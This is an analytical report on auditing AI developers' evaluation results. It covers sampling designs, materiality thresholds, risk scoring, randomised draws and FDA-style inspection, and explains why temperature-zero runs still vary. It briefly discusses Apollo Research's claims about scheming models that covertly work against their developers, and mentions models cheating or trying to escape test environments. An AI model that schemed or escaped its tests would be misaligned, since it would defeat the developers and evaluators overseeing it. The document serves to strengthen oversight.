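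Election audits are a better model than financial audits because ballots, like evaluation results, have no dollar value. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes sampling batches of ballots in proportion to an upper limit on the error each batch could contain, and notes that in finance this limit is the recorded dollar value. For evaluations, the equivalent is how much an error in a result could change a decision, above all the decision to release the model.

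For example, the checker might give a weight of 8 to the four results that the release decision directly depends on, 2 to twelve supporting results, and 1 to the other 64. The weights add up to 120, so 12 draws are spaced 10 apart. Each of the four main results then has an 80% chance of selection, each supporting result 20%, and each of the others 10%. In a simple random draw of 12, each result would have a 15% chance.

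Weighting makes the checker less likely to catch misreports among results with low weights. If the four misreports were the four main results, the checker would almost certainly draw at least one. If all four were among the results with a weight of 1, the chance would be roughly one in three, compared with 49% in a simple random draw. The weights reflect which misreports the checker most wants to catch, and a developer that helped to set them could steer the checker away from its weakest results.

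Auditors could also give more weight to results close to a capability threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a score of 49% should be more likely to be re-run than a score of 10%, because a smaller error could have hidden a crossing. But a developer that heavily understated a score would move it away from the threshold and make a re-run less likely. A result's importance to the release decision is harder to manipulate, because the developer's safety policy usually settles it before anyone runs the test. It is better to weight results mainly by importance, and to use closeness to the threshold only to raise a result's weight.

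*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how auditors can also use side information about each item, such as an AI system's prediction of the errors, to improve an estimate of the misstated share of the total. If the predictions are good enough, auditors can set each item's chance of selection directly from them. Auditors can still generalise from the sample because it is drawn at random with known chances. If a checker instead picks the results that look most suspicious, the findings apply only to those results.

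### Materiality

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) treats an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the financial statements. To set the threshold, auditors often start with a percentage, such as 5% of a company's pre-tax profit, and then apply judgement. According to the standard, the main users of a public body's statements are often legislators and regulators, whose decisions may not be economic. Someone checking dangerous-capability results is in a similar position, because those results may also inform decisions that are not economic.

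A fixed percentage threshold encourages companies to keep deliberate misstatements just below it. In 1999 the SEC, the US securities regulator, reported that more companies were using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their reported earnings. Its staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which sets out their interpretation and is not a formal rule. The bulletin rejects the argument that a 4% overstatement of income must be immaterial because it is below 5%. It accepts a percentage as a first step but lists circumstances in which a much smaller error may be material. Most of these circumstances have a rough counterpart in AI evaluation.

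| A small accounting error may be material if it | A small error in a reported result may be material if it |
| --- | --- |
| turns a loss into income | moves a score across a capability threshold |
| masks a change in a trend | hides that a new model is less safe than the last one |
| hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | puts the model just ahead of a rival |
| affects compliance with regulation | lets the developer avoid a required safeguard |
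| concerns something the company can measure precisely | concerns automatically scored answers, not a grader's judgement |

An error of two percentage points can therefore be trivial or decisive. If a developer reports 91% on a mathematics benchmark and the true figure is 89%, few people would change their minds about the model. If it reports 49% on a virology test and the true figure is 51%, and its own policy requires safeguards above a threshold of 50%, the developer has skipped safeguards it should have applied.

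Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out either. The SEC's staff say that a company that materially overstates its revenue has misled investors even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves its earnings correct. Similarly, an understated virology score is no less serious because the developer also understated its programming benchmark score. But small errors in the same direction can add up. If ten benchmark scores are each one point too high, no single error may matter, but together they could put the model at the top of a ranking based on the average.

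The bulletin also warns against assuming that a small error is immaterial if managers made it on purpose, since they presumably thought it would matter to investors. The same applies to a developer that deliberately lowers a score by a point, though a re-run alone will seldom show intent.

### Setting the tolerable difference before the re-run

Auditors set materiality while they plan the audit. If a checker sets the threshold only after a re-run comes back three points higher, the developer will have a reason to call the difference trivial, and the checker, after months of work, may be tempted to overstate its importance.

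Before a re-run, the checker can write down which decision depends on the result and the nearest score that would change that decision. In the virology example, the reported score is 44% and the threshold is 50%. A tolerance equal to the six-point gap would leave no room for errors the checker doesn't find. Auditors deal with this by planning their work around performance materiality, which they set below the amount that would be material overall. If the checker sets the tolerance at half the gap, or three points, any re-run above 47% is a mismatch and needs an explanation, even if still below the threshold.

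The tolerance can differ by direction. A re-run at 38% would not change the decision, so the checker might allow a drop of ten points. A larger drop would still suggest that something was wrong with one of the two runs. For a benchmark with no threshold, the checker can use the comparison readers are most likely to make. If the developer reports 91% and its closest rival has 88%, a tolerance of half the gap would be 1.5 points.

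This method sometimes gives a tolerance too small to test. With a reported score of 49%, half the gap to the threshold is half a point, or one task on a 200-task test, and chance alone can easily change the outcome of one task. The checker should recognise this in advance and either plan many repeated runs or report that the score is too close to the threshold for a re-run to settle which side it is on.

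ISA 320 requires the auditor to record the materiality figures and the reasons for them, and to revise them if new information would have led to a different choice at the start. A checker could date its list of tolerances and leave a copy with someone outside both organisations. The developer shouldn't see the list before publishing its scores. The SEC's staff describe managers who misstate earnings by just less than the accepted percentage, and a developer that knew the tolerances could misstate its scores in the same way.

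### Results missing from the list

Readers need to know whether a developer left out any results, as well as whether the published ones are accurate. Among the claims that a company makes in its accounts, AS 1105 distinguishes existence or occurrence (the recorded items are real) from completeness (the company has recorded everything it should have). An auditor can test whether recorded items are real by starting from the accounts and looking for the evidence behind each entry. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from evidence outside the accounts and check that the matching items were recorded, because a sample of recorded items can't include one that the company left out.

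The auditor therefore draws the sample from a source that should include the missing items. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor can sample shipping documents and check that each shipment appears in the accounts. To look for unrecorded debts, the auditor can sample payments made after the end of the year and check when the company first owed the money.

For AI evaluations, the closest equivalent to a shipping document is the developer's log of computing jobs. The checker can draw evaluation runs at random from this log and trace each one to a published result or a good reason for leaving it out. This would reveal unfavourable tests that the developer never reported, as well as the four lower-scoring runs when the developer published only the best of five. The checker can also compare the developer's safety policy with the system card, since the policy may commit the company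 to tests that the card leaves out.

All of this requires access to internal records, which may be incomplete. The checker can compare the logs with computing bills or individual teams' testing schedules, but a developer trying to deceive the checker could still run a test on machines the checker doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to be able to rule out "materially significant deception" only at the highest of their four assurance levels.

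### Where evaluation results differ from invoices

As the figures above show, even if 12 re-runs out of 80 match the reported results, the other 68 could still include many misreports. But because there are few evaluation results, the checker can sometimes cover a whole category. Auditors may examine every item if they can automate the work. If 50 of the 80 results came from question sets that the checker could re-run automatically, the 12 more laborious re-runs could all go to the other 30. With two misreports among those 30, the chance of drawing at least one would be 65%, compared with 28% for two among 80.

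The results also measure different things, so the checker cannot add up their errors as an auditor adds up errors in invoices, which are all amounts of money. A three-point error on a mathematics benchmark does not indicate how large an error on a virology test might be. The checker can estimate how many of the 80 results are misreports, but not a meaningful total error. Auditors who divide a list into groups may project what they find only within the same group, so the checker likewise cannot use twelve clean re-runs of question sets to draw a conclusion about trials with human volunteers.

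Auditors also have experience of how often errors occur. The National Academies' chapter cites a study of 55 sets of customer debts in which the median share of items with errors was 2.4%. In 26 inventory audits, the median was 15.4%. The researchers used data with unusually many errors, so these rates are probably higher than normal, but they show that inventories need more checking than customer debts. People checking AI evaluations have much less experience of which kinds go wrong most often.

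Evaluation results are correlated, since one team may have produced most of them with the same harness, grading model and snapshot. The sampling formula still gives 49% whichever four results are wrong, provided the draw is random. But 12 clean re-runs are weaker evidence of a developer's general care than they seem, because ten of them may have tested the same software. A fault in software that the checker borrowed from the developer could also affect all ten.

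## How to choose which results to re-run

A simple random draw of 12 results from 80 gives each a 15% chance of a re-run, regardless of how much it mattered to the model's release. Most checkers would rather pick the results themselves, usually the surprising, safety-critical or near-threshold ones that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Each of those choices is sensible, but picking every result this way leaves the rest of the list unexamined and lets developers predict what will be re-run. A checker can avoid both problems by choosing some results for their risk and drawing the rest of the sample at random.

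### The procedure

1. The checker asks for the full list of reported results before telling the developer which ones, or which kinds, it might re-run. For each result the list gives the score, the snapshot, the settings and any decision that used it.
2. The checker fixes the list by computing a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It publishes the code or leaves it with someone outside both organisations. The developer does the same for its snapshots, harness code and stored transcripts.
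3. The checker scores each result for risk, using a guide it wrote before the list arrived.
4. The checker re-runs the highest-scoring results with certainty.
5. The checker draws the remaining re-runs at random from everything else on the list.
6. The checker records the risk score of all 80 results, the reason for each choice and any departure from the guide.

The first two steps have to come before the others because a developer that knows the checker will repeat its virology test can quietly correct that one result or leave it off the list. An honest developer may find a mistake while compiling the list, so the checker can accept corrections until the draw, as dated additions to the list. After the draw, a correction to a selected result should count as a misreport that the check exposed.

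The written record also protects the checker. A developer whose result fails may complain of being singled out, and a reader who sees 12 clean re-runs may suspect that the checker chose easy ones. The checker can answer both by pointing to reasons it wrote down and dated before the first re-run.

### Scoring the risk

How much a misreport would matter depends on how much weight the result had in a release or safeguard decision, and on how close the reported score was to a threshold, meaning the nearest score that would have changed the decision. As with weighted sampling, closeness should be used only to raise a result's priority, not to lower the priority of results far from a threshold.

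Four more factors affect how likely a misreport is. The first is surprise, which is how far a result falls from what the checker would expect based on earlier models or outside scores. Suppose a developer's last model scored 41% on the virology test, and its new model, which is better at almost everything else, scores 30%. The drop is more likely to come from a broken harness or the model refusing to answer than from a real loss of knowledge. Checking surprising results is a better way to find mistakes than lies, because anyone who invents a score will choose a plausible one.

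Discretion is the freedom that staff had in running or scoring the test. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. METR disclosed this, but a developer in the same position could choose the treatment it preferred and publish one number. Agent tests usually deserve a higher score for discretion than multiple-choice questions. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening a test from a model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variance.

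Undocumented settings are common, and they make it hard to tell a misreport from a difference in method. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside bodies on what they disclosed. Thirteen gave no information about the access and resources behind the evaluation, such as computing power, time, or whether safeguards were on, and none gave a full account. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies often don't show whether their elicitation was any good. It describes models that lacked crucial tools or gave up too early, but acknowledges that these examples are cherry-picked. The checker should ask how far a missing setting could move the score, because a yes-or-no mark won't separate the results if nearly all of them lack some setting. For example, an unstated token budget in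 a cyber evaluation is far more serious than an unstated temperature on a multiple-choice test.

Past discrepancies are mismatches that earlier checks found in the same test, in the same team's work, or in results scored with the same script. Faults tend to recur when their cause hasn't been fixed. The checker should divide the number of discrepancies by the number of re-runs. Otherwise, a developer that has been checked many times will look worse than one that has never been checked.

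A simple way to combine the factors is to give each one 0, 1 or 2 points. The checker adds weight and closeness to get the consequence, adds the other four factors plus 1 to get the likelihood, and multiplies the two sums. The extra 1 keeps a high-consequence result from scoring zero when the other four factors are all 0. The results below are invented.

| Result | Weight | Closeness | Surprise | Discretion | Undocumented settings | Past discrepancies | Risk score |
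| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology test, 44% against a threshold of 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Agent test of AI research, graded by people, lower than the last model's score | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| Honesty test graded by a second model, with a scoring script that failed last year | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Mathematics benchmark, 91% against a rival's 88% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

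The agent test is a much higher priority for re-running than the virology test, even though its score is further from the threshold, because much more could have gone wrong with it. The numbers are only accurate enough to rank the tests.

### Six by risk and six at random

Suppose the checker re-runs the six results with the highest risk scores and draws six more at random from the other 74. If any of the four misreports is among the top six, the checker is certain to re-run it. If all four are among the other 74, the random draw has a 29% chance of including at least one, compared with 49% if all 12 re-runs are chosen at random.

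| Chosen by risk | Chosen at random | Chance of re-running a misreport if all four lie outside the risk picks | How often the risk picks must include a misreport to match 12 random re-runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 49% | – |
| 3 | 9 | 40% | 14% |
| 6 | 6 | 29% | 27% |
| 9 | 3 | 16% | 39% |
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 49% |

If the six results with the highest risk scores have a 50% chance of including a misreport, the mixed design has a 65% chance of re-running at least one, which is much higher than the random draw's chance. If they have only a 10% chance of including one, the mixed design's chance falls to 36%, which is lower than the random draw's. The two designs do equally well at 27%, which is also the chance that six results picked at random would include at least one of the four misreports, so the mixed design is better whenever the risk scores do better than chance.

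Choosing results by risk score will probably catch more of a careless developer's errors than choosing at random, because complicated and poorly documented tests leave more room for mistakes and a careless team has no reason to keep its mistakes out of them. A developer that misreports on purpose and knows what checkers look for can put its false results in tests with low risk scores, so that choosing by score catches fewer of them than choosing at random.

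Targeting also weakens what the checker can conclude about the results it didn't re-run. If the checker re-runs 12 results at random and all are clean, as many as 16 of the 80 results could still be misreports, at 95% confidence. In the mixed design, only the six random re-runs are evidence about the 74 results not picked for risk, and if all six are clean, as many as 28 of those 74 could still be misreports. The checker also has to treat failures in the two groups differently. One misreport among the six random re-runs suggests about 12 among the 74, but one among the risk picks counts only as itself, because the checker chose that result for looking suspicious.

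The random re-runs also test the risk scores. If, across many models, results chosen for their high risk scores fail no more often than results chosen at random, the scores aren't helping checkers find results that fail. Twelve re-runs of one model are too few to tell, which is a good reason for checkers to publish and pool their risk scores.

For a developer that nobody has checked before, it is reasonable to start by splitting the re-runs evenly between results that bear on the release decision and the rest of the list. A checker mainly concerned with protecting that decision could use nine of twelve re-runs on the first group and three on the second, but would then learn almost nothing about the second group.

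### Keeping the choice unpredictable

The Frontier Model Forum's members are developers, so the companies being checked already know which results outsiders tend to repeat and can distort the others. A developer can also lower a false result's risk score by documenting it fully and choosing an unsurprising number. Keeping the scoring guide secret helps a little, but anyone who has read the Forum's description can guess most of the guide.

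Choosing some of the re-runs at random gives every result a minimum chance of being checked, no matter how well the developer knows the guide. Each of the other 74 results has a 6 in 74, or 8%, chance of a re-run. That is a low chance of checking any single misreported result, and whether it deters anyone depends on the penalty as well as the odds.

The checker should name the selected results only after the developer has fixed the list and preserved the files. It can name the random ones one at a time, so that until the last draw the developer can't assume any remaining result won't be re-run. Complete surprise is rarely possible, because a cyber range or a harness for agent tasks can take weeks to set up and the developer usually has to help. But the fingerprints provide most of the protection that surprise would, because if the developer swaps a snapshot after the draw, the new file won't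 match the recorded fingerprint. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the original file was the right one.

Outsiders also need to know that nobody rigged the draw. The two sides can agree in advance to use numbers that neither controls, such as the winning numbers of a named lottery on a date after the list is fixed. They enter these into a published program that shuffles the numbers 1 to 74, and the first six in the shuffled order are the sample. Anyone can repeat the shuffle without learning the names of confidential tests, because the program needs only the numbers. The checker then can't redraw until an easy sample comes up, and the seventh result can't replace one that the developer says it is unable to supply.

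### Who selects

The developer is the worst party to choose which results to re-run, because it knows better than anyone which of its tests are weak. Even if someone else chooses, the developer can influence the outcome by limiting which results are eligible. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research limits access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) likewise concluded that the companies keep considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate. Some limits are unavoidable in a four-month pilot, but in a re-run programme they could defeat the purpose of sampling. If the developer cuts the list of 80 results to the 40 it is sure of, re-running 12 of those at random will find nothing wrong.

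A checker has the expertise to judge discretion and surprise, but its own interests can also bias its choice. It may prefer tests that are cheap or familiar, and if the developer pays its fees, it may prefer not to find problems. NPR describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. Readers can seldom judge how much this matters in a given case, because only three of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues graded disclosed anything about how the evaluators were selected or paid.

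A third body, such as a regulator, has no contract to lose. It may not know enough to tell a suspicious score from an ordinary one, but it could hold the fingerprints and run the random draw, because neither task requires knowledge of AI or access to the tests. The checker would score the risks. The developer could object to a choice in writing, on grounds of safety or feasibility, but couldn't remove a result from the list.

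### What developers have promised

Developers promise much less than this in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, including whether third parties replicate capability evaluations. On that criterion, Anthropic scored highest at 50%, a mark for partial measures with important gaps, and OpenAI came next at 25%. Both companies left outside involvement to their own discretion, which also lets them decide which tests outsiders repeat.

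The same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, led with the same scores on replication of stress tests, which probe whether safeguards hold. Anthropic received its score for committing to share evaluation materials publicly. OpenAI's commitment applies if it thinks outside testing is necessary and good testers are available. The other ten developers scored 10% or less. Anthropic's policy also provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, but would not have to check the results.

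These marks are for written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice. Anthropic's marks are also out of date, because Stelling and colleagues assessed its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Choosing carefully which results to re-run achieves little if the developer can withhold the findings. All twelve developers scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outsiders report. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's later terms with Apollo, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better on this point. They let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and they let Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

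### Starting from claims

Apollo Research would organise the work around claims instead of scores. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, particularly those about scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer. A companion post, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims that a developer must be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong evaluations and red-teaming found no tendency to subvert, that the model never tried to subvert its developer during internal use, and that its reasoning would reveal any attempt. In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo will cover the first claim in one report and the other three in another.

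To score a result's weight, a checker can write down each safety claim and list the results that support it. If only one test supports a claim, that test deserves the full two points, even if the system card mentions it only briefly.

The exercise also identifies claims that a checker would miss by starting from a list of scores. Re-runs bear most directly on the claim about evaluations and red-teaming. The first claim on Apollo's list is about training incentives, and the evidence on it is in training data, reward records and intermediate versions of the model. A checker could therefore re-run all 80 published results without examining that claim.

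## How the US drug regulator chooses clinical trial sites to inspect

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States runs its own trials and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One trial can involve hundreds of hospitals and clinics, called sites, which all follow the same written plan, the protocol. FDA staff inspect an average of two or three sites per trial, according to Alfaro's *FDA's Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs* (2024), and they need the findings before the agency decides on approval. A checker who can re-run only 12 of 80 AI evaluation results is in a similar position. The FDA has been choosing sites to inspect for decades and has published much of its method.

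### The Bioresearch Monitoring programme

The FDA inspects trial sites under its Bioresearch Monitoring programme, which covers everyone involved in FDA-regulated research, including the doctors in charge of trial sites (clinical investigators), the companies that sponsor trials, their contractors, laboratories and ethics boards. Inspectors check that researchers protected the participants and that the data are sound. According to PHUSE, a non-profit group that works on clinical-trial data, this has become harder because trials have more sites, more of the sites are abroad, and the FDA has few inspectors and tight review deadlines.

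No rule requires an inspection for every application. According to Alfaro, the FDA usually asks for one when the drug is a new molecule, or when a company wants approval for a new dose, use or group of patients. It may also ask for one because there are signs of a problem, such as patients or doctors finding out who was getting the drug and who was getting the placebo.

The FDA's Office of Scientific Investigations chooses the sites together with the agency's medical reviewers and statisticians, and field investigators from a separate inspections office visit them. In fiscal year 2023, the Office of Scientific Investigations completed reviews for 128 applications, which led to 418 inspections or remote assessments, according to the FDA's *Office of Scientific Investigations Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* (2024). Of these, 351 were of clinical investigators and 67 were of sponsors or contractors.

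### From the sponsor's dataset to a ranking

The sponsor first gives the FDA a list of every site in each major trial, a list of its contractors, and patient-by-patient data for each site. It also submits a summary file called clinsite, which the FDA uses to compare sites. Sponsors used to send this information in many formats, which slowed inspection planning. The FDA's *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of NDA and BLA Content* (2024) requires a single format from December 2026.

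The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring Technical Conformance Guide* (2024) defines the 41 variables in the file. There is a row for each treatment arm at each site, so a trial that compares a drug with a placebo at 100 sites produces 200 rows, or 400 if it has two main outcomes. Many of the variables only identify the trial, the site and the doctor in charge. The rest include:

- how many patients the site screened, how many it treated, and how many dropped out
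- the main result in each arm
- deaths, and counts of serious and non-serious adverse events
- counts of protocol deviations, with important ones listed separately
- whether the financial interests that the site's investigators disclosed add up to $25,000 or more.

The sponsor reports each arm's result at a site separately and does not calculate the site's treatment effect. If 60% of patients on the drug and 35% of patients on the placebo improved at one site, the FDA can calculate the 25-point difference. If the difference across the whole trial is 8 points, that site is worth examining more closely.

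FDA staff then use the Clinical Investigator Site Selection Tool to calculate a total risk for each site. Alfaro lists six inputs: enrolment, the efficacy outcome, complaints, the number of serious adverse events, the number of protocol deviations, and the time since the last inspection. The sponsor's file supplies four of these, and the FDA adds the complaints and inspection dates from its own records. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Refines Inspection Process*, an older account of the tool, also mentions the investigator's experience, information about the region, and outliers in the data.

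Reviewers use the ranking as one factor in choosing sites. They also consider how serious the protocol deviations were, since a simple count could rank a site with five late blood tests above one that gave a patient the wrong drug. They look at how much each site affects the trial's overall result, and at problems the sponsor has raised itself, for example by closing a site early. They also look for reports of unblinding that nobody recorded as a protocol deviation.

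The sponsor has some influence over the ranking because it decides which deviations to label as important. The FDA can check those labels against the patient-level data, where the sponsor must describe every deviation.

The FDA tries to choose sites early in its review so that the company has time to respond to the findings. If inspectors find a serious problem at one site, the FDA may also inspect more sites or the sponsor.

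### What happens at a site

Inspectors take the patient-level data to the site and compare them with the original records. They check the main results, adverse events and protocol deviations, and may copy any records they need. The FDA asks sponsors for raw measurements as well as the figures calculated from them. In a pain trial, for instance, the inspector should have the scores that patients wrote in their diaries, because an average could be wrong even if every diary is genuine.

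Alfaro describes a late-stage trial in which a doctor had to rate each patient on ten scales before a three-hour infusion and enter the ratings on an electronic device during the examination. Time stamps showed that the doctor had started entering two patients' ratings at 12:45 and 12:52, after their infusions had ended at 12:30 and 12:40. The doctor said the examinations had taken place before the infusions but had no notes to prove it. The investigator in charge of the site said the doctor had entered the ratings from memory. For some patients, the doctor had also logged in as a colleague, although the doctor was not supposed to have access to data that might show who was receiving the drug.

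The inspector proposes one of three classifications, and the Office of Scientific Investigations makes the final decision after considering the evidence and the site's response. "No action indicated" means the inspector found nothing objectionable. "Voluntary action indicated" means there were problems, but not serious enough for regulatory action. "Official action indicated" means the problems were serious and the office recommends regulatory action.

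The site with the late ratings received the middle classification, but the office doubted the site's data enough to recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the trial's statistical analysis under different assumptions. Reviewers can leave out the affected patients, or a whole site, and see whether the drug still beats the placebo. An inspection finding can therefore affect the trial's result even if the FDA takes no action against the site.

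### Inspection counts and outcomes

The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* gives the outcomes of clinical investigator inspections across all its product centres. The FDA counts each inspection in the year it finalises the classification, which may be later than the year of the visit.

| Fiscal year | No action | Voluntary action | Official action | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
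| 2020 | 429 | 110 | 5 | 544 |
| 2021 | 350 | 82 | 5 | 437 |
| 2022 | 408 | 87 | 9 | 504 |
| 2023 | 536 | 136 | 9 | 681 |
| 2024 | 484 | 110 | 15 | 609 |

Over the five years, about 80% of the inspections found nothing objectionable and 1.5% led to the most serious classification. The most common problems included departures from the protocol and inadequate records. The FDA picks sites for their risk and makes some visits in response to complaints, so sites chosen at random would probably do better.

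The final classifications may also understate what inspectors found. Citeline's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies* reported that inspectors had complained to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that the FDA's drugs centre downgraded their recommendations. The centre could have good reasons, since it also considers the site's reply. An outsider who sees only the final classification can't tell how often the centre and the inspectors disagreed.

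More recent figures cover drugs only. The FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 590 inspections and remote assessments of investigators, sponsors, contractors and ethics boards in 2025. The office wrote 141 inspection summaries for the staff who review applications and sent 14 warning letters.

### Whether a few sites are enough

In 2007 the inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, estimated that the FDA had inspected 1% of clinical trial sites between fiscal years 2000 and 2005. The FDA had made 2,856 inspections that involved a site visit, but it had no complete list of sites, so the inspector general estimated the total number of sites from a public registry of trials. Fox News' *Clinical Trial Inspections Overlooked, Study Finds* gives that total as 350,000.

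The inspector general also found that the FDA seldom disqualified investigators or their data after finding serious problems at trial sites. According to CenterWatch, the agency found such problems 348 times in that period, but disqualified investigators only 26 times and their data only twice.

The 1% estimate is almost twenty years old and covers all kinds of trials, including many that never supported an application for a new drug. But Applied Clinical Trials gives the same figure for investigators named in new drug applications. Coverage is higher in the trials that the FDA chooses to inspect. For example, inspecting three sites in a 100-site trial would cover 3% of them.

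If five of the 100 sites had unreliable data, three sites chosen at random would have only a 14% chance of including any of them. The FDA therefore depends heavily on its ranking to find unreliable sites.

The FDA can tolerate missing some sites with bad data, because a single site rarely decides the outcome of a large trial. Suppose a drug's true advantage over the placebo is 10 percentage points, and one of 100 equally large sites invents its data to show an advantage of 100 points. The whole trial would then show an advantage of 10.9 points. A site with many more patients could distort the result more, which is a good reason to count enrolment as a risk. The FDA also inspects sponsors and contractors, because a mistake in the sponsor's statistical analysis could affect the whole result even if every site were honest.

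### How far the comparison with AI evaluations holds

An AI developer is more like a trial's sponsor than one of its sites. It usually builds the harness, runs the test and scores the answers itself, so there are no 99 other sites whose data would dilute an error. If a virology score is wrong, the checker can't drop it and rely on the other 79 results, because they measure other things. The FDA's practice of inspecting two or three sites per trial therefore doesn't justify re-running only two or three evaluations.

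Suspicious results are also harder to spot in AI evaluations because there are no other sites for comparison. The FDA can compare a trial site with others that gave the same drug to similar patients under the same protocol. A checker can compare a developer's score with other companies' scores on the same benchmark, but those scores come from different models, so differences are expected.

Within a single evaluation, however, a checker can sometimes compare graders in the way the FDA compares trial sites. If five people each grade a random share of the answers, their average marks should be similar, so a grader who is far more generous than the others stands out. The checker could recalculate the score without that grader's marks, as the FDA's reviewers can do with a site's data. A trial with human novices in several laboratories would have actual sites to compare.

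An FDA inspector has to judge a trial's result from its records, because repeating the trial would require new patients and perhaps years. Someone checking an AI evaluation can re-run it, which gives much more direct evidence of whether the score is reliable.

Records can still reveal things that a re-run can't. In Alfaro's case, repeating the trial with new patients would not have shown that the doctor had entered the original ratings late. Similarly, suppose a developer's graders knew which answers came from the new model and marked them generously. A checker whose graders didn't know this would get a lower score but might not know why. The original grading files could show what the developer's graders had seen. It makes sense to ask for these records before a re-run starts, since the checker will need them if the scores don't match.

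The FDA also has much more power to get records than most checkers of AI evaluations, who depend on what the developer agrees to share. It can require sponsors to submit data in a fixed format, and its inspectors can copy the records they find.

Some of the information the FDA uses to compare sites would also help a checker judge how likely an AI result is to be wrong, but some has no useful equivalent in AI evaluations.

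| Information about a trial site | Closest equivalent in an AI evaluation | How useful it would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients screened and treated | Tasks prepared and tasks scored | Very useful; shows whether the developer removed tasks |
| Dropouts | Attempts that crashed, ran out of budget or were left out | Very useful; these choices can change the score |
| Protocol deviations | Departures from the stated method, such as a changed prompt | Useful if staff recorded them |
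| Main result in each arm | Scores on each group of tasks, for this model and the last one | Fairly useful, but the groups may differ in difficulty |
| Complaints and time since last inspection | Staff reports and earlier re-runs | Useful in principle, but few such records exist |
| Adverse events | Refusals, cheating, or attempts to escape the test environment | Limited; sometimes these are what the test measures |
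| Investigators' financial interests | Staff pay and shares | Limited; most staff have a stake in every result |
| Location | None | None |

The counts of tasks and attempts would be the easiest to collect, because a harness can record them automatically. A developer could supply them for all 80 results in one file before the checker chose which to re-run. If a test began with 250 tasks and the published score covered 200, the checker could ask who removed the other 50 and whether that person had already seen how the model did on them.

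## Why the same model scores differently from run to run

A checker can get a different score from the developer's even when re-running the test with the right snapshot, harness and settings. Part of the difference comes from chance in how the model writes its answers, and part from the machines and services involved in the test. A checker who doesn't know how much a score normally varies can't tell whether the developer misreported it or the difference is due to chance.

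### How a model picks each token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these numbers into probabilities, picks a token at random according to them, and adds it to the text the model uses for the next step.

The temperature setting changes the probability of each token before the software picks one. Suppose the model gives one token a 60% chance and another a 40% chance. At a temperature of 1 the chances stay as they are, and at 0.5 they become 69% and 31%. At zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

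### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

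*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a common explanation of why the order of additions changes. Graphics chips (GPUs) split the work among many cores, and the order depends on how the chip schedules that work. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). A chip that repeats exactly the same multiplication gets exactly the same answer, and generating text with a language model normally involves no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

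Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can do a whole sum for one request. That would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the software splits each sum among several of them. This groups the additions differently, which changes the rounding errors. Users can't see how many other people are sending requests, so these changes seem random to them.

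These errors are tiny and only matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, but in another answer to the same question, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the two answers can become increasingly different.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

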